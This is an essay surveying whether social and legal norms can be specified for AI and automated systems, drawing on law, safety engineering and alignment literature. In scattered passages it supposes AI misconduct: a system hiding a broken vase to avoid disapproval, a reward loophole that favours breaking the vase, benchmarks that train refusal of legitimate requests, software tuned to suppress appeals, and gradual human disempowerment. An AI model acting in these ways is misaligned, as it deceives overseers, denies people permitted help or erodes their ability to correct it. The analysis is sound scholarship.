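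Leveson and three colleagues replied to Perrow in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They agreed that backup parts have limits, but argued that he was pessimistic because he treated redundancy as the engineer's main defence. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the interactions or loosen the coupling. For example, a company that holds the purchasing agent's payments for a day loosens the coupling between a bad decision and a loss. Kroll and colleagues give this reply some support, because they find that people usually knew in advance about the dangers behind famous disasters.

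That finding is also a problem for Leveson, because if organisations repeatedly ignore dangers they know about, a better analysis will not protect them unless it changes what their leaders do. Loosening the coupling also adds delay, which a company under competitive pressure may remove for the same reason it bought the agent. Accidents of this kind are avoidable in principle, but a safety engineer who can't change the pressure should still expect some.

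Perrow thought that society should give up technologies whose accidents were both inevitable and catastrophic, including nuclear power. Leveson's approach can lead to rejecting a particular use of a technology without condemning the whole technology. Dobbe reaches such a conclusion about AI, writing that in many safety-critical settings the more logical choice may be to avoid general-purpose systems and build simpler ones that engineers can analyse.

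## Whether a norm can be written as a specification

A constraint such as "the car must be able to stop for anyone who steps out" is easy to check once somebody has supplied the distances and the braking rate. Engineers have more trouble with "drive considerately" or "treat applicants fairly", and some critics conclude that nobody can fully specify a norm. They argue that people decide a norm's unclear cases with a judgement they share with others in their community. A specification has to settle its cases in advance, so on this view an engineer who turns a norm into a specification loses part of it.

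Each step needs checking, but a simpler problem affects even a norm with no unclear cases. People break norms, and a description of a system may not include that possibility.

### When people break the rule

Jones and Sergot (1995), in *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, discuss the library regulations at Imperial College London. They argue that designers need deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, as soon as they have to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. One overdue book makes the factual claim "Every loan lasts at most three weeks" false, but "Every loan ought to last at most three weeks" remains true however many books are overdue.

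If a programmer builds the library's software on the factual claim, the program treats a book in its fifth week as an error in the data. It has no instruction to send a reminder or charge a fine, because that instruction would never apply if nobody were late. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the programmer has written an optative statement as an indicative one, like the engineer who assumed that people wait for the green signal.

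Programmers can easily treat a norm as something that cannot be violated because in computing, as Logrippo (2007) observes in *Normative Systems*, a forbidden behaviour is simply one that will not take place. He contrasts the commandment against stealing, which states a requirement without specifying what happens to a thief, with the Code of Hammurabi, which gives a rule for each case, such as repaying thirty times the value of an animal stolen from a temple. A designer who expects violations needs both the requirement and rules for what happens when it is broken.

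Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, write a norm as

pre → [a]viol,

which means that whenever the condition *pre* holds, doing *a* leads to a state that counts as a violation. In the library, *pre* could be "the loan is three weeks old" and *a* "keeping the book another day". The designer can then enforce the norm in two of the ways that Bench-Capon describes. *Regimentation* removes *a* from the borrower's options, like the chains on his machine gunners. A sanction, such as a fine and a ban on further loans, changes the consequences.

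A library can regiment a limit of five books per person, because the software can refuse a sixth loan. It can regiment the return of an e-book by making the file stop opening after three weeks. But it can't make a borrower return a paper book, so it has to rely on a sanction.

Sanctions bring a further difficulty when a person has to impose them, because that person may choose not to. A librarian, for example, might waive a friend's fine. In the model that Grossi and colleagues use, the agent starts with a payoff of 1 for breaking the rule and 0 for keeping it, and an enforcer who does her job reverses these payoffs. If the enforcer gets 1 for following her own instructions and 0 for ignoring them, the only equilibrium is for both people to comply. Otherwise the library needs a rule for librarians, and perhaps someone to enforce that rule. This chain of enforcement ends only at a level where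 violations are impossible or the sanction is automatic.

Regimentation avoids this series but allows no exceptions. Bollards, for example, block even an ambulance. People who make norms often prefer sanctions because they allow exceptions.

Grossi and colleagues also describe a middle course, in which the system lets an action go ahead and reverses it if it turns out to be a violation. If a game forbids rolling a six, the players can roll the die and cancel any six instead of banning dice. Holding the purchasing agent's payments for a day works similarly. This suits actions that can be undone, so it wouldn't work for a collision.

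None of these methods helps a designer who can't say what counts as a violation. The company can block its purchasing agent from spending more than 1,000 euros, but before it can enforce a rule that the agent must "deal honestly with sellers", somebody has to decide which messages are dishonest.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of unclear cases in a 1958 essay and in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

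Hart thought that better drafting could reduce the number of such cases but never eliminate them, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. If the council never thought of electric toy cars, it didn't weigh the children's pleasure against other people's quiet. Somebody therefore has to make that choice, because the rule doesn't contain the answer.

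Suppose an engineer programs a park gate to keep out vehicles, and defines a vehicle as anything with a motor that weighs more than 50 kilograms. The definition can be applied to every object, but the gate stops a disabled visitor in a 100-kilogram powered wheelchair and admits a 45-kilogram electric scooter that can do 60 kilometres an hour. The engineer can add an exception for wheelchairs and a limit on speed, but will have to make another decision when the next unforeseen object arrives, perhaps a delivery robot.

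Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought Hart had underestimated the difficulty. He imagined local people who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule's purpose gives little reason to exclude it. If Fuller was right, even an apparently clear case depends on the rule's purpose, which a definition of "vehicle" can't supply.

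Engineers can still specify the settled part of a norm when some cases are unclear. Hart insisted that rules have a core of settled meaning, since otherwise they could guide nobody. For example, the formula for a safe following distance turned part of a driver's duty of care into numbers, once somebody had chosen the limits on braking. The first step of the argument is therefore true, but it shows only that a specification will need additions or corrections for unclear cases. Such cases may still be frequent for a large fleet. If one journey in a thousand involves an unclear case, a fleet that makes 50,000 journeys a day will meet 50 of them daily.

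### How contracts get by with gaps

People often handle unclear cases in their agreements with one another. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, examines how they do so and why a machine's reward function lacks the same support.

An ideal contract would state what one party owes the other for every action in every state of the world. Economists call this a complete contingent contract, and people can rarely write one. Even a simple promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

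Some gaps in contracts exist because people can't think of everything, because drafting another clause would cost more than it is worth, or because no court could verify whether the clause applied. People leave other gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge decide later with better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find close parallels in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. Designers overlook situations, save effort, lack a technique for teaching a system what matters, or release a first version and plan to improve it.

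Contracts still work because they rely on a great deal that their text leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier AI safety research, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and then finds a vase in its path. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each box and loses 0.1 for the extra time it takes to walk around the vase. It then gains 0.1 by knocking the vase over, even if the vase is worth 50 to its owner. A human mover with the same pay and no instructions about vases would walk around it, because she knows that the owner could charge her for the damage, that other customers might hear about it, and that she would feel ashamed.

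The mover's real contract therefore includes an *implied term* about breakages. Courts and customs supply such terms, and both parties know this when they agree. The owner can expect the mover to avoid obstacles he forgot to mention, and she can expect not to have to finish the job if he locks her out.

The right answer changes with the setting, which supports the second step of the argument. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, the mover should probably let the vase break. If the vase is sacred to those people, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all of a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want to build systems that can, like the mover, predict how the community would judge an action and count its disapproval against the action.

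Until designers have such systems, they may do better to weaken the rewards for what they can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a result from economics about workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't capture. Similarly, it is easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but hard to reward it for letting other drivers merge. A strong reward for speed would outweigh a weak and unreliable reward for courtesy, so the designer may need to reduce the reward for speed for the reward for courtesy to have any effect.

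Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018, when a robot's reward function was often nearly all it had to guide it. A language model trained on human writing can usually identify breaking a vase as bad, but it may describe a norm correctly and still break it to complete its task. A system that minimises expected disapproval could do so by hiding a broken vase, and it would follow the community's prejudices as readily as its sensible rules.

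### Settling cases in advance

Some norms concern how people reach a decision as well as the result, so an engineer who specifies only the result can lose something even in a clear case. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue this about fairness in machine learning. They describe five "traps" for designers who leave out social context:

- The *framing trap* is modelling too little of the system, such as leaving out the judge who reads a risk score.
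- The *portability trap* is reusing a design from one social setting in another where it misleads or does harm.
- The *formalism trap* is failing to account for the full meaning of a social concept, which mathematics alone can't settle.
- The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it.
- The *solutionism trap* is failing to consider that the best answer may involve no technology.

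The formalism trap is the most relevant to specifications. Selbst and colleagues first point out that mathematical definitions of fairness conflict. For example, journalists at ProPublica criticised COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, because its error rates differed between racial groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally accurate for each group.

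A score that predicts reoffending can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose that two groups have 100 people each, and that 50 in the first and 20 in the second will reoffend. The score flags 40 people in the first group, 30 of them correctly, and 16 in the second, 12 of them correctly. In both groups, 75% of the flags are correct. But the score wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. Which comparison matters more can't be settled by calculation. Selbst and colleagues say that it has to depend on the social context. An employer's first screening of applications might call for a different choice from a decision about whom to keep in jail.

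"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" raises the possibility that no mathematical definition of fairness is valid, because fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable. It is procedural because the same outcome can be lawful or unlawful depending on how it came about. For example, an American employer may generally dismiss a worker, but not because of her race.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule shows how much a formula can leave out. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold. That ratio alone does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The employer may show that its hiring test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants may then show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates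 less. A program that checked only the ratio would flag some lawful employers. It would also pass an employer who hired 45 of the women but rejected another because she was a woman.

Fairness is *contextual* because people make distinctions all the time, and only knowledge of a particular society tells them which ones are wrong. It is *contestable* because court cases, legislation and campaigns keep changing its meaning. Selbst and colleagues warn that "code calcifies", meaning that a program holds on to one definition while the argument continues. (Why law in particular needs to remain open to challenge is a separate question.)

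A defender of specification can answer that engineers can specify procedures as well as outcomes. A hiring system could calculate the ratio, send every low result to a person who considers whether the test is necessary, and record that person's reasons. Selbst and colleagues also recommend attending to process and treating people as part of the system along with the software. Their criticism therefore applies to specifications that treat a formula as the whole of fairness, but not to formal methods in general.

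*Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) responds to the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who objects that law written as code merges making a rule, interpreting it and applying it into one act. A program produces its result without leaving room for the disputes people can have over what "reasonable" means in an ordinary statute. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* accepts that nobody can ever be sure that a formalisation is correct, and proposes that designers expect errors at every level and build in ways for people to appeal a decision and for courts to overrule it.

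The third step of the argument is therefore too strong as it stands. A specification must define what the machine will do in every case, but that can be to stop and ask. Many systems instead apply a default. A firewall, for example, must accept or reject every packet of data, and Logrippo notes that when no rule applies, Cisco's firewalls reject the packet and Linux firewalls accept it. Both are complete, but each applies its default to cases that nobody considered. He adds that in law, people often regard filling such gaps as a judge's job.

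A norm can be kept without specifying all of it in the machine if the cases the specification doesn't cover are referred to a person. This works well for a disputed job application, which can wait a week, but is less useful for a car that has to act within half a second.

### Systems that learn norms

A designer could also let the system learn a norm from examples and texts, as people largely do. Three recent proposals take this route.

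In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they would commit crimes for their users. They also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights. An agent that can read statutes and judgments doesn't need a programmer to translate them into code, so it could handle words like "reasonable" much as a lawyer does.

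Noam Kolt and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest that AI systems could adopt legal rules as well as the methods of interpretation that courts developed to deal with unclear wording. They also suggest that legal concepts could guide designers on problems of trust and cooperation. In the park example, an agent might look at earlier decisions about bicycles and ask what the council was trying to achieve. These methods give the agent a disciplined way to reach an answer, although two good lawyers using them can still disagree.

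Joel Leibo and colleagues (2024) start from custom instead of law in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They suggest that people often act by completing a pattern, roughly by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this. In their account, norms depend on the setting, change over time and persist partly because people punish violations. Some norms are explicit, but people follow others that they can't put precisely into words. If this account is right, a system trained to continue human patterns could learn norms that no engineer could write down.

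All three proposals make the fourth step of the argument less certain, because a learned norm may keep much of what a written definition loses. Experiments can partly settle whether it does, and the results so far are mixed.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could judge if behaviour was acceptable under local etiquette, using about 2,600 short descriptions of social situations from 75 countries. Even when the prompt included the relevant norm, the best model was right less than 82% of the time, compared with more than 95% for people. The models also did better on English-speaking cultures than on those of the Global South. Newer models would probably score higher, but the result shows that including a norm in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it correctly.

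In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked leading models which side should win on each of 500 hard questions from real cases, using the settings that make answers as repeatable as possible. The models sometimes changed sides on an identical question, with the steadiest model doing so on roughly a tenth of the questions and the least steady on about half. Judges disagree about hard cases too, but an appeal court can choose one answer that binds the courts below it, whereas a model's earlier answer does not bind its later ones.

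In *Silicon Formalism*, by contrast, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case about a car accident that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so only 52% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to follow a rule that gives a clear answer. It is harder to interpret as evidence of good judgement, because some of the judges may have departed from the rule to reach a result they thought fairer. The experiment also used only one dispute, with a known correct answer, so it can't show how the model would handle a case that the law leaves open.

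Designers who have a system learn a norm from examples still have to specify the norm, by choosing the examples, the people who label them and the test of whether training has worked. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed how researchers in language technology make these choices. They searched 37,260 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for papers published between 2022 and August 2025. They used keyword searches, automatic grouping and reading by three annotators to narrow these to 281 papers on the social desirability of AI behaviour.

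The annotators' most common label for a paper's goal was "underspecified". In 32 papers about safety, researchers typically turned social norms into sets of harmful prompts, *refusal targets* (requests that the model should decline) and rubrics for scoring its answers. Dönmez and Falenska found that researchers often inherited these standards from existing datasets without checking whether they were valid or suited the people who would use the system.

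Suppose one of the harmful prompts asks how to open a locked door without a key. A refusal counts as a pass, even if the person asking is a locksmith's apprentice or a locked-out tenant. The norm against helping burglars depends on who is asking and why, but the test includes only the request. A model that learns from such tests learns a rule as rigid as one an engineer wrote by hand, and harder to find because it isn't written down.

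These findings cover only part of the research on alignment. The survey draws on one archive, and the safety group makes up about 11% of its 281 papers. Dönmez and Falenska also found papers that based their measures on established theories of values or moral judgement. Researchers need fixed tests to compare models, and a list of clear cases is a reasonable sample of a norm, as long as nobody treats a high score as proof that the model has learned the whole norm.

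### A solid line and a blocked lane

Suppose a driverless car in Britain comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane. A solid white line runs down the middle of the road on the car's side. The simplest specification is never to cross a solid line, and the engineer can regiment it by making the car unable to cross one. The car then waits until the van leaves, while a queue grows behind it.

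Britain's Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line in the middle of the road, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 miles per hour or less. Lawmakers foresaw that the line would sometimes block a road and wrote down the exceptions, so an engineer can copy them into a specification.

"The road is clear" is fairly easy to specify. If a driverless car drives 30 metres on the wrong side of the road at 5 metres per second, it takes 6 seconds. An oncoming car at 30 miles per hour covers about 80 metres in that time, so the driverless car should be able to see at least 110 metres of empty road (the two distances combined), plus a margin.

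"Stationary" is harder to specify than it looks, because a van waiting at a red light is stationary too, and the Code doesn't invite drivers to overtake the queue. The words "if necessary" exclude this, but there is no obvious way to measure necessity. The engineer could let the car pass any vehicle that has not moved for 30 seconds, but some red lights last longer than that, while a driver who sees a man unloading a sofa knows at once that there is no point in waiting. Hazard lights and an open rear door would help the car tell an unloading van from a queuing one, although some drivers also use hazard lights at the back of a queue.

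If the van were a mobility scooter travelling at 8 miles per hour, the Code's list of slow traffic would not include it. A car that followed the list would stay behind the scooter for seven and a half minutes on a mile of road. Many human drivers would pass it with care. A car that learned from them would probably do the same, but it might also learn from those who cross solid lines on blind bends. The regulations behind the Code also allow a driver to cross the line because of circumstances outside her control, and lawyers could argue about whether a slow scooter qualifies. A law-following car would have to apply one interpretation, and every car in the fleet should apply the same one.

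The engineer could use the written exceptions for cases like the parked van, keep the 110-metre rule as a fixed limit on every exception, and have the car ask a remote operator about anything else. Asking takes longer than a human driver's decision, but a car behind a scooter can wait. The operators will soon develop habits. If they approve every request to pass a scooter, the company will have added an exception to the traffic code, and it should report this to the regulator before it trains the cars to pass scooters without asking.

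## Whether some practices should stay outside the designer's control

A fleet operator's own exception to a traffic rule may be sensible, but no legislature gave the operator the power to make it. This objection would hold even if engineers could specify the whole traffic code perfectly. Dean and colleagues relied on a similar objection when they described certain dynamics as "protected by law or custom". Other writers have developed it with arguments about who may change a norm, whether people can contest a rule, and what designers fail to learn when people stop complaining.

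### Who may change a norm

The argument from authority is short:

1. Only bodies that answer to the public may change the norms of public life.
2. Companies that develop AI systems are not such bodies.
3. These companies therefore may not set out to change public norms, even to make people safer.

Hildebrandt (2017) comes close to the first premise in *Saved by Design?*. She argues that engineers increasingly design the choices people face in everyday life, and that most people can't find out the rules behind those choices. She wants democratically made law to regain its monopoly on setting society's defaults. In the slides *legal protection by design*, Hildebrandt (2020) also calls it naive to set out to design the ideal world, and asks who considers that world ideal and for whom.

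A default setting can look purely technical. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with published arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had chosen a lower confidence threshold than it recommended for such a risky task.

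Whoever sets that threshold also decides how many innocent people the police will question. Suppose the police compare 50,000 faces at a festival with a list of suspects. If the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, the police will question 50 innocent people. A stricter threshold might reduce the rate to one in 100,000, or one wrong match every two festivals, but the police would then miss more of the suspects. Amazon settled its design with the customers who meant to use the software, and people like those at the festival had no part in that agreement.

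Evidence of safety doesn't resolve the complaint that people weren't consulted. Dobbe and colleagues note that Waymo regularly published safety reports on its cars, but Phoenix residents still objected that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be part of the test.

But the first premise is too broad. People don't vote on how close to stand to a stranger, and campaigners, shopkeepers and novelists change customs without asking permission. A carmaker could presumably also run advertisements that encourage people to wait for the green signal. The premise is more plausible for laws and for changes that people have no real chance to refuse, as would be the case if a fleet of cars stopped late to frighten pedestrians into waiting.

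A developer also can't avoid changing norms by declining to think about them. Pedestrians learn to step out in front of cautious cars whether or not the company wants this. Dobbe and colleagues quote Ben Green's view that remaining apolitical is itself a political stance, because it maintains the status quo. A developer who deploys a fleet of these cars goes further and changes the status quo. If the argument applies only to deliberate changes, it sets a lower standard for a careless developer than for a thoughtful one who causes the same change.

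Defenders of the argument can reply that an objective is more dangerous than a side effect. If an operator aims to make walkers wait, each person who keeps stepping out counts as a failure, and the operator has a reason to look for stronger methods. If the change is a side effect, the operator has no such reason and may lose little by reducing it. Path-specific objectives rest on the same distinction. But the distinction excuses developers only for effects they don't know about. A developer who has seen a month of data showing people stepping out at 12 metres instead of 20 is choosing to let the effect continue if the cars keep running in the same way.

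A public process can give permission for effects like this. A city could license the fleet for a year, require the operator to publish how close to the cars people step out, and hold a hearing for people who use the crossing. The licence should lapse unless the council renews it, so that the company has to ask again. Public bodies are slow, and Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades, while technology changes rapidly. If the cars could run until the council stopped them, delay would favour the company.

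A plan can be permitted and still be unwise. Parliament had the right to protect London's local authorities, but doing so left the city with a fragmented electricity supply. The argument from authority can establish who should decide about the crossing, but engineers still have to work out whether the decision is safe.

### Being able to disobey, argue and appeal

Even a legislature might have reason not to build some of its rules into machines. The argument runs as follows:

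1. Legal rules protect people partly because people can dispute what a rule means in their own case.
2. To do so, they need to be able to disobey the rule, argue against it, or appeal to someone who can overrule it.
3. Software can put a rule into effect before anyone has done any of these things.
4. Designers should therefore not build legal rules into machines in a way that removes these abilities.

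Hildebrandt, in *Legal Protection by Design*, distinguishes two projects. *Legal by design* means translating a legal rule into software so that people comply automatically, as with a contract that a program carries out by itself. She considers the phrase a contradiction, because a rule that nobody can disobey is "not law but discipline or administration". *Legal protection by design* means requiring the people who build a system to include the protections that law has traditionally given. Her examples include software that outsiders can test and default settings that add procedural checks. She also cites the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to build data protection into their systems, and the AI Act's duties to keep logs and allow human oversight.

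Hildebrandt is therefore asking engineers to do more design work. They must treat people's ability to contest a decision as their concern too, because their design choices determine whether people keep that ability.

Her reasons are partly historical. Printing gave people fixed texts to read, compare and disagree about, and their disagreements made final rulings necessary. COHUBICOL's *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, a study from a research project on computational law, describes law as an argumentative practice rather than the application of logic or statistics. Software can interfere with this practice by leaving people no choice, as an automatic contract does. It can also predict the outcome of a case from earlier ones without giving the person an argument to answer.

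In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a chapter from the same project, Laurence Diver examines "rules as code", the drafting of legal rules in a form that computers can use. He arranges its uses along a spectrum rather than rejecting the idea. At one end, software adds information to an ordinary statute to make it easier to search. Next, officials use code to check a draft law's logic. Further along, companies and government agencies build rules translated into code into their own services. At the far end, a legislature enacts the code itself and machines enforce it. The risk that people will be unable to contest a rule grows along the spectrum, because fewer people interpret the rule before it takes effect.

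Suppose a law required every car to have a speed limiter that the driver could not override. A woman is taking a badly bleeding friend to a hospital 10 kilometres away. The journey takes 12 minutes at the limit of 50 km/h, but would take 7.5 minutes at 80 km/h. Under an ordinary speed limit, she could drive faster and explain herself to a court later. The limiter prevents her from breaking the rule, so no court considers whether it should have applied to her. It would also enforce mistakes in its map, such as a limit of 30 km/h on a road where the signs allow 80 km/h.

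But her freedom to disobey puts other people at risk. With the braking figures used earlier, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 26 metres, and one at 80 km/h in about 60. If a man steps out 40 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, but the faster one hits him at more than 50 km/h, causing harm that no appeal can undo.

The legislature could allow an override that records the journey and requires the driver to justify it afterwards. This would reduce safety somewhat, but courts would hear the unusual cases. Even without an override, the limiter isn't necessarily wrong just because Hildebrandt would classify it as administration. A locked gate at a railway crossing also fits her definition, and few people object to it. Drivers could still challenge the limiter law in court or vote against the politicians who passed it.

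Automated refusals of welfare benefits are different, because nobody can disobey a refusal. Suppose a claimant receives a supplement only if she lives alone, and her brother stays with her for three weeks after an operation. An official might decide that he is a guest and not a resident, but a program that checks the address register would stop her payment that night. She needs to know the reason, reach someone who can overrule the program, and keep receiving money until that person decides, because an appeal could take four months and her savings might last only three weeks. If a statistical model had refused her because she resembled people who committed fraud, there might not even be a reason she could dispute.

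Software that only gives advice can do similar harm. Diver mentions a benefits calculator whose answer people treat as legally accurate, though it may not be. If the answer is wrong, someone who believes it may never apply for benefits, and so never receive a refusal they could appeal.

The second premise therefore needs to be narrower. People need some effective way to dispute a rule before it does them serious harm, and the right way varies from case to case. A driver can accept a limiter she can't disobey if she has other ways to challenge it, while the claimant depends entirely on argument and appeal.

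Critics can object that appeals favour people with time, money and education, whereas software applies the same rule to everyone. Officials can also use their discretion to discriminate. Diver accepts that legal texts are often obscure and expensive to use, and that digital technology has an important role in solving this.

Equal treatment does little good, though, if the program makes the same mistake about everyone with a convalescent brother. An agency could instead reduce the burden of appealing by sending every automated refusal to an official. Reviewing 20,000 refusals a year at 15 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, roughly the work of three full-time staff. Like any human overseers, the officials would need enough time and authority to disagree with the program.

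### Complaints as evidence

An appeal can do more than help the person who makes it, because it may also show the designers that their system is wrong. This leads to an argument about correction:

1. Designers can't list in advance every harm their system will do.
2. Objections from the people it affects reveal harms the designers left out.
3. A system that influences who objects, or what they object to, distorts this evidence.
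4. People's ability to object should therefore stay outside the system's control.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in a later version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, support the first premise with an account of vagueness. Their standard example is a heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, it is unclear which grain turns the heap into something else. The word "safe" has the same problem. A car that passes a walker at a distance of 3 metres is driving safely and one that passes at 10 centimetres isn't, but people may disagree about 1 metre. Dobbe and colleagues connect three philosophical views of vagueness with different kinds of feedback:

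- *Epistemicism* holds that there is a sharp boundary, even if nobody knows where it is. Designers who think this way try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, for example by recording how far walkers draw back from passing cars.
- *Ontic incomparabilism* holds that no set of descriptions can capture everything that matters in the world. Its supporters emphasise refusal, such as a neighbourhood's decision to reject the cars altogether.
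- *Semantic indeterminism* holds that the boundary depends on how a community uses the word. The matching form of feedback is about equitable outcomes, such as whether wheelchair users have more near misses than other people.

Dobbe and colleagues consider each kind of feedback incomplete on its own. Records of pedestrians' behaviour leave out a blind resident who has stopped going out because she can't hear the electric cars. A neighbourhood's refusal doesn't show the company what would be acceptable. Two groups could have the same number of near misses because the cars endanger both.

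They therefore want designers to make room for *dissent*, which they define as deliberate feedback that lies outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges agreement on the specification. A letter from the blind resident would qualify, because no sensor was set up to detect her problem. If the company makes its cars hum, she can go out again, but people who live on the street lose some of their quiet. People can't settle this choice by measuring the hum. The philosopher Ruth Chang would call it a hard choice if neither option is better, the two aren't equally good, and it still matters which one people choose.

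Dobbe and colleagues look for points in development where people need a way to object. When a project begins, the organisers have to include enough people while still reaching a decision. Later they have to choose what the model should represent, and check the system both against its specification and in real use. Once it is running, people need to be able to leave it or speak up, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. A passenger who dislikes the fleet can take a bus, but a pedestrian depends on voice because she can't easily leave the streets where the cars drive.

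Designers may also have to leave some social dynamics out of the model on purpose. Dobbe and colleagues say that such a choice should rest on people's right to determine their own affairs. For instance, a fleet operator could predict which residents are likely to complain and send its cars down other streets. Complaints would fall, but the cars would still frighten people who don't complain. The designer therefore has good reason not to model who is likely to complain, but that decision should be recorded. If people still disagree after discussing such choices, Dobbe and colleagues would keep open the option of not building the system.

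Evidence of errors can disappear quickly once a system influences complaints. Suppose a benefits office refuses 20,000 claims a year, and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. One in ten of the wrongly refused people appeals and wins, so the office learns of 100 errors. It then lets software choose the wording and timing of the refusal letters, and rewards the software for reducing appeals. After the software changes the letters, only one in fifty of the wrongly refused people appeals and wins, so the office learns of 20 errors. Its recorded error rate has fallen from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the true rate is still 5%.

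The office could recover some of this evidence by checking refusals at random. Among 400 refusals it would expect to find about 20 errors, which would show that appeals were missing most of them. But auditors look for mistakes they already recognise. If the audit manual counts every overnight guest as a resident, they will mark the refusal in the convalescent brother's case as correct, whereas a complaint could reveal that the manual is wrong.

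Dissent is hard to keep outside the designer's control, partly because somebody has to design the channels for it. Even a designer who wants to leave objections alone will influence who makes them and what they can object to. A form with a menu of six complaints can't accept a seventh, and a hearing at eleven in the morning suits retired people better than those with jobs.

The best reply is that a designer can create a channel for complaints without controlling what people say through it. The fleet's operator could offer a telephone number and a blank form, and send every message to a board that the company doesn't appoint. The company's engineers could use the complaints to change the cars, but nobody would have a target for the number of messages received.

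This separation is never complete. If someone uses a language model to send 10,000 complaints overnight, the board will have to filter them, and the filter may discard the blind resident's letter. A channel also achieves little if nobody has to act on the complaints it receives. Dobbe and colleagues want democratic oversight with enough power to respond to new dangers, especially those from systems that private companies and states run.

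### Institutions that may fail if designers leave them alone

These arguments depend on legislatures, courts and other institutions continuing to serve people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could undermine this even if designers never try to change an institution. On their account, humanity could permanently lose influence over its economy, culture and states without any AI system seizing power.

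People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. People also have implicit influence, because institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that treats people badly may lose revenue, and its soldiers may refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence may matter more and that people overlook it because they have never seen institutions work without it.

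Taxes show how this influence could shrink. Suppose a government raises 100 in taxes, 60 of it from wages. A general strike that halved wages would cost the government 30% of its revenue. If AI then replaces most workers, taxes on wages might bring in 10 while taxes on AI profits bring in 150. The same strike would then cost the government about 3% of its revenue. Citizens would still have the right to strike, but the government would have much less reason to meet their demands.

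Each step towards this could appeal to the people who take it. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose business to faster rivals, and states may fear falling behind other states. A fix can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government supports unemployed workers by distributing wealth from AI, their incomes become safer, but the workers now depend on a state that depends less on them.

The earlier arguments depend on conditions that this scenario threatens. A legislature may stop answering to the public once it no longer needs the public's work or consent. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could come to draft and interpret laws too complex for people to understand without AI. People would then be unable to argue their own cases, even though they would still have the right to appeal.

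The evidence is mainly plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons. One comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is one exception, since it has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, which may be a reason to strengthen institutions early. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted technological progress. An interruption would give institutions time to adapt, though it wouldn't remove the incentives to replace people.

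Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AI systems may decide or own, taxing AI revenue, and creating faster and more representative democratic processes. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. Limits reduce some of AI's benefits, so companies have a reason to evade them, and countries that adopt them unilaterally may lose power to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to maintain human values and agency in systems that combine people, institutions and AI.

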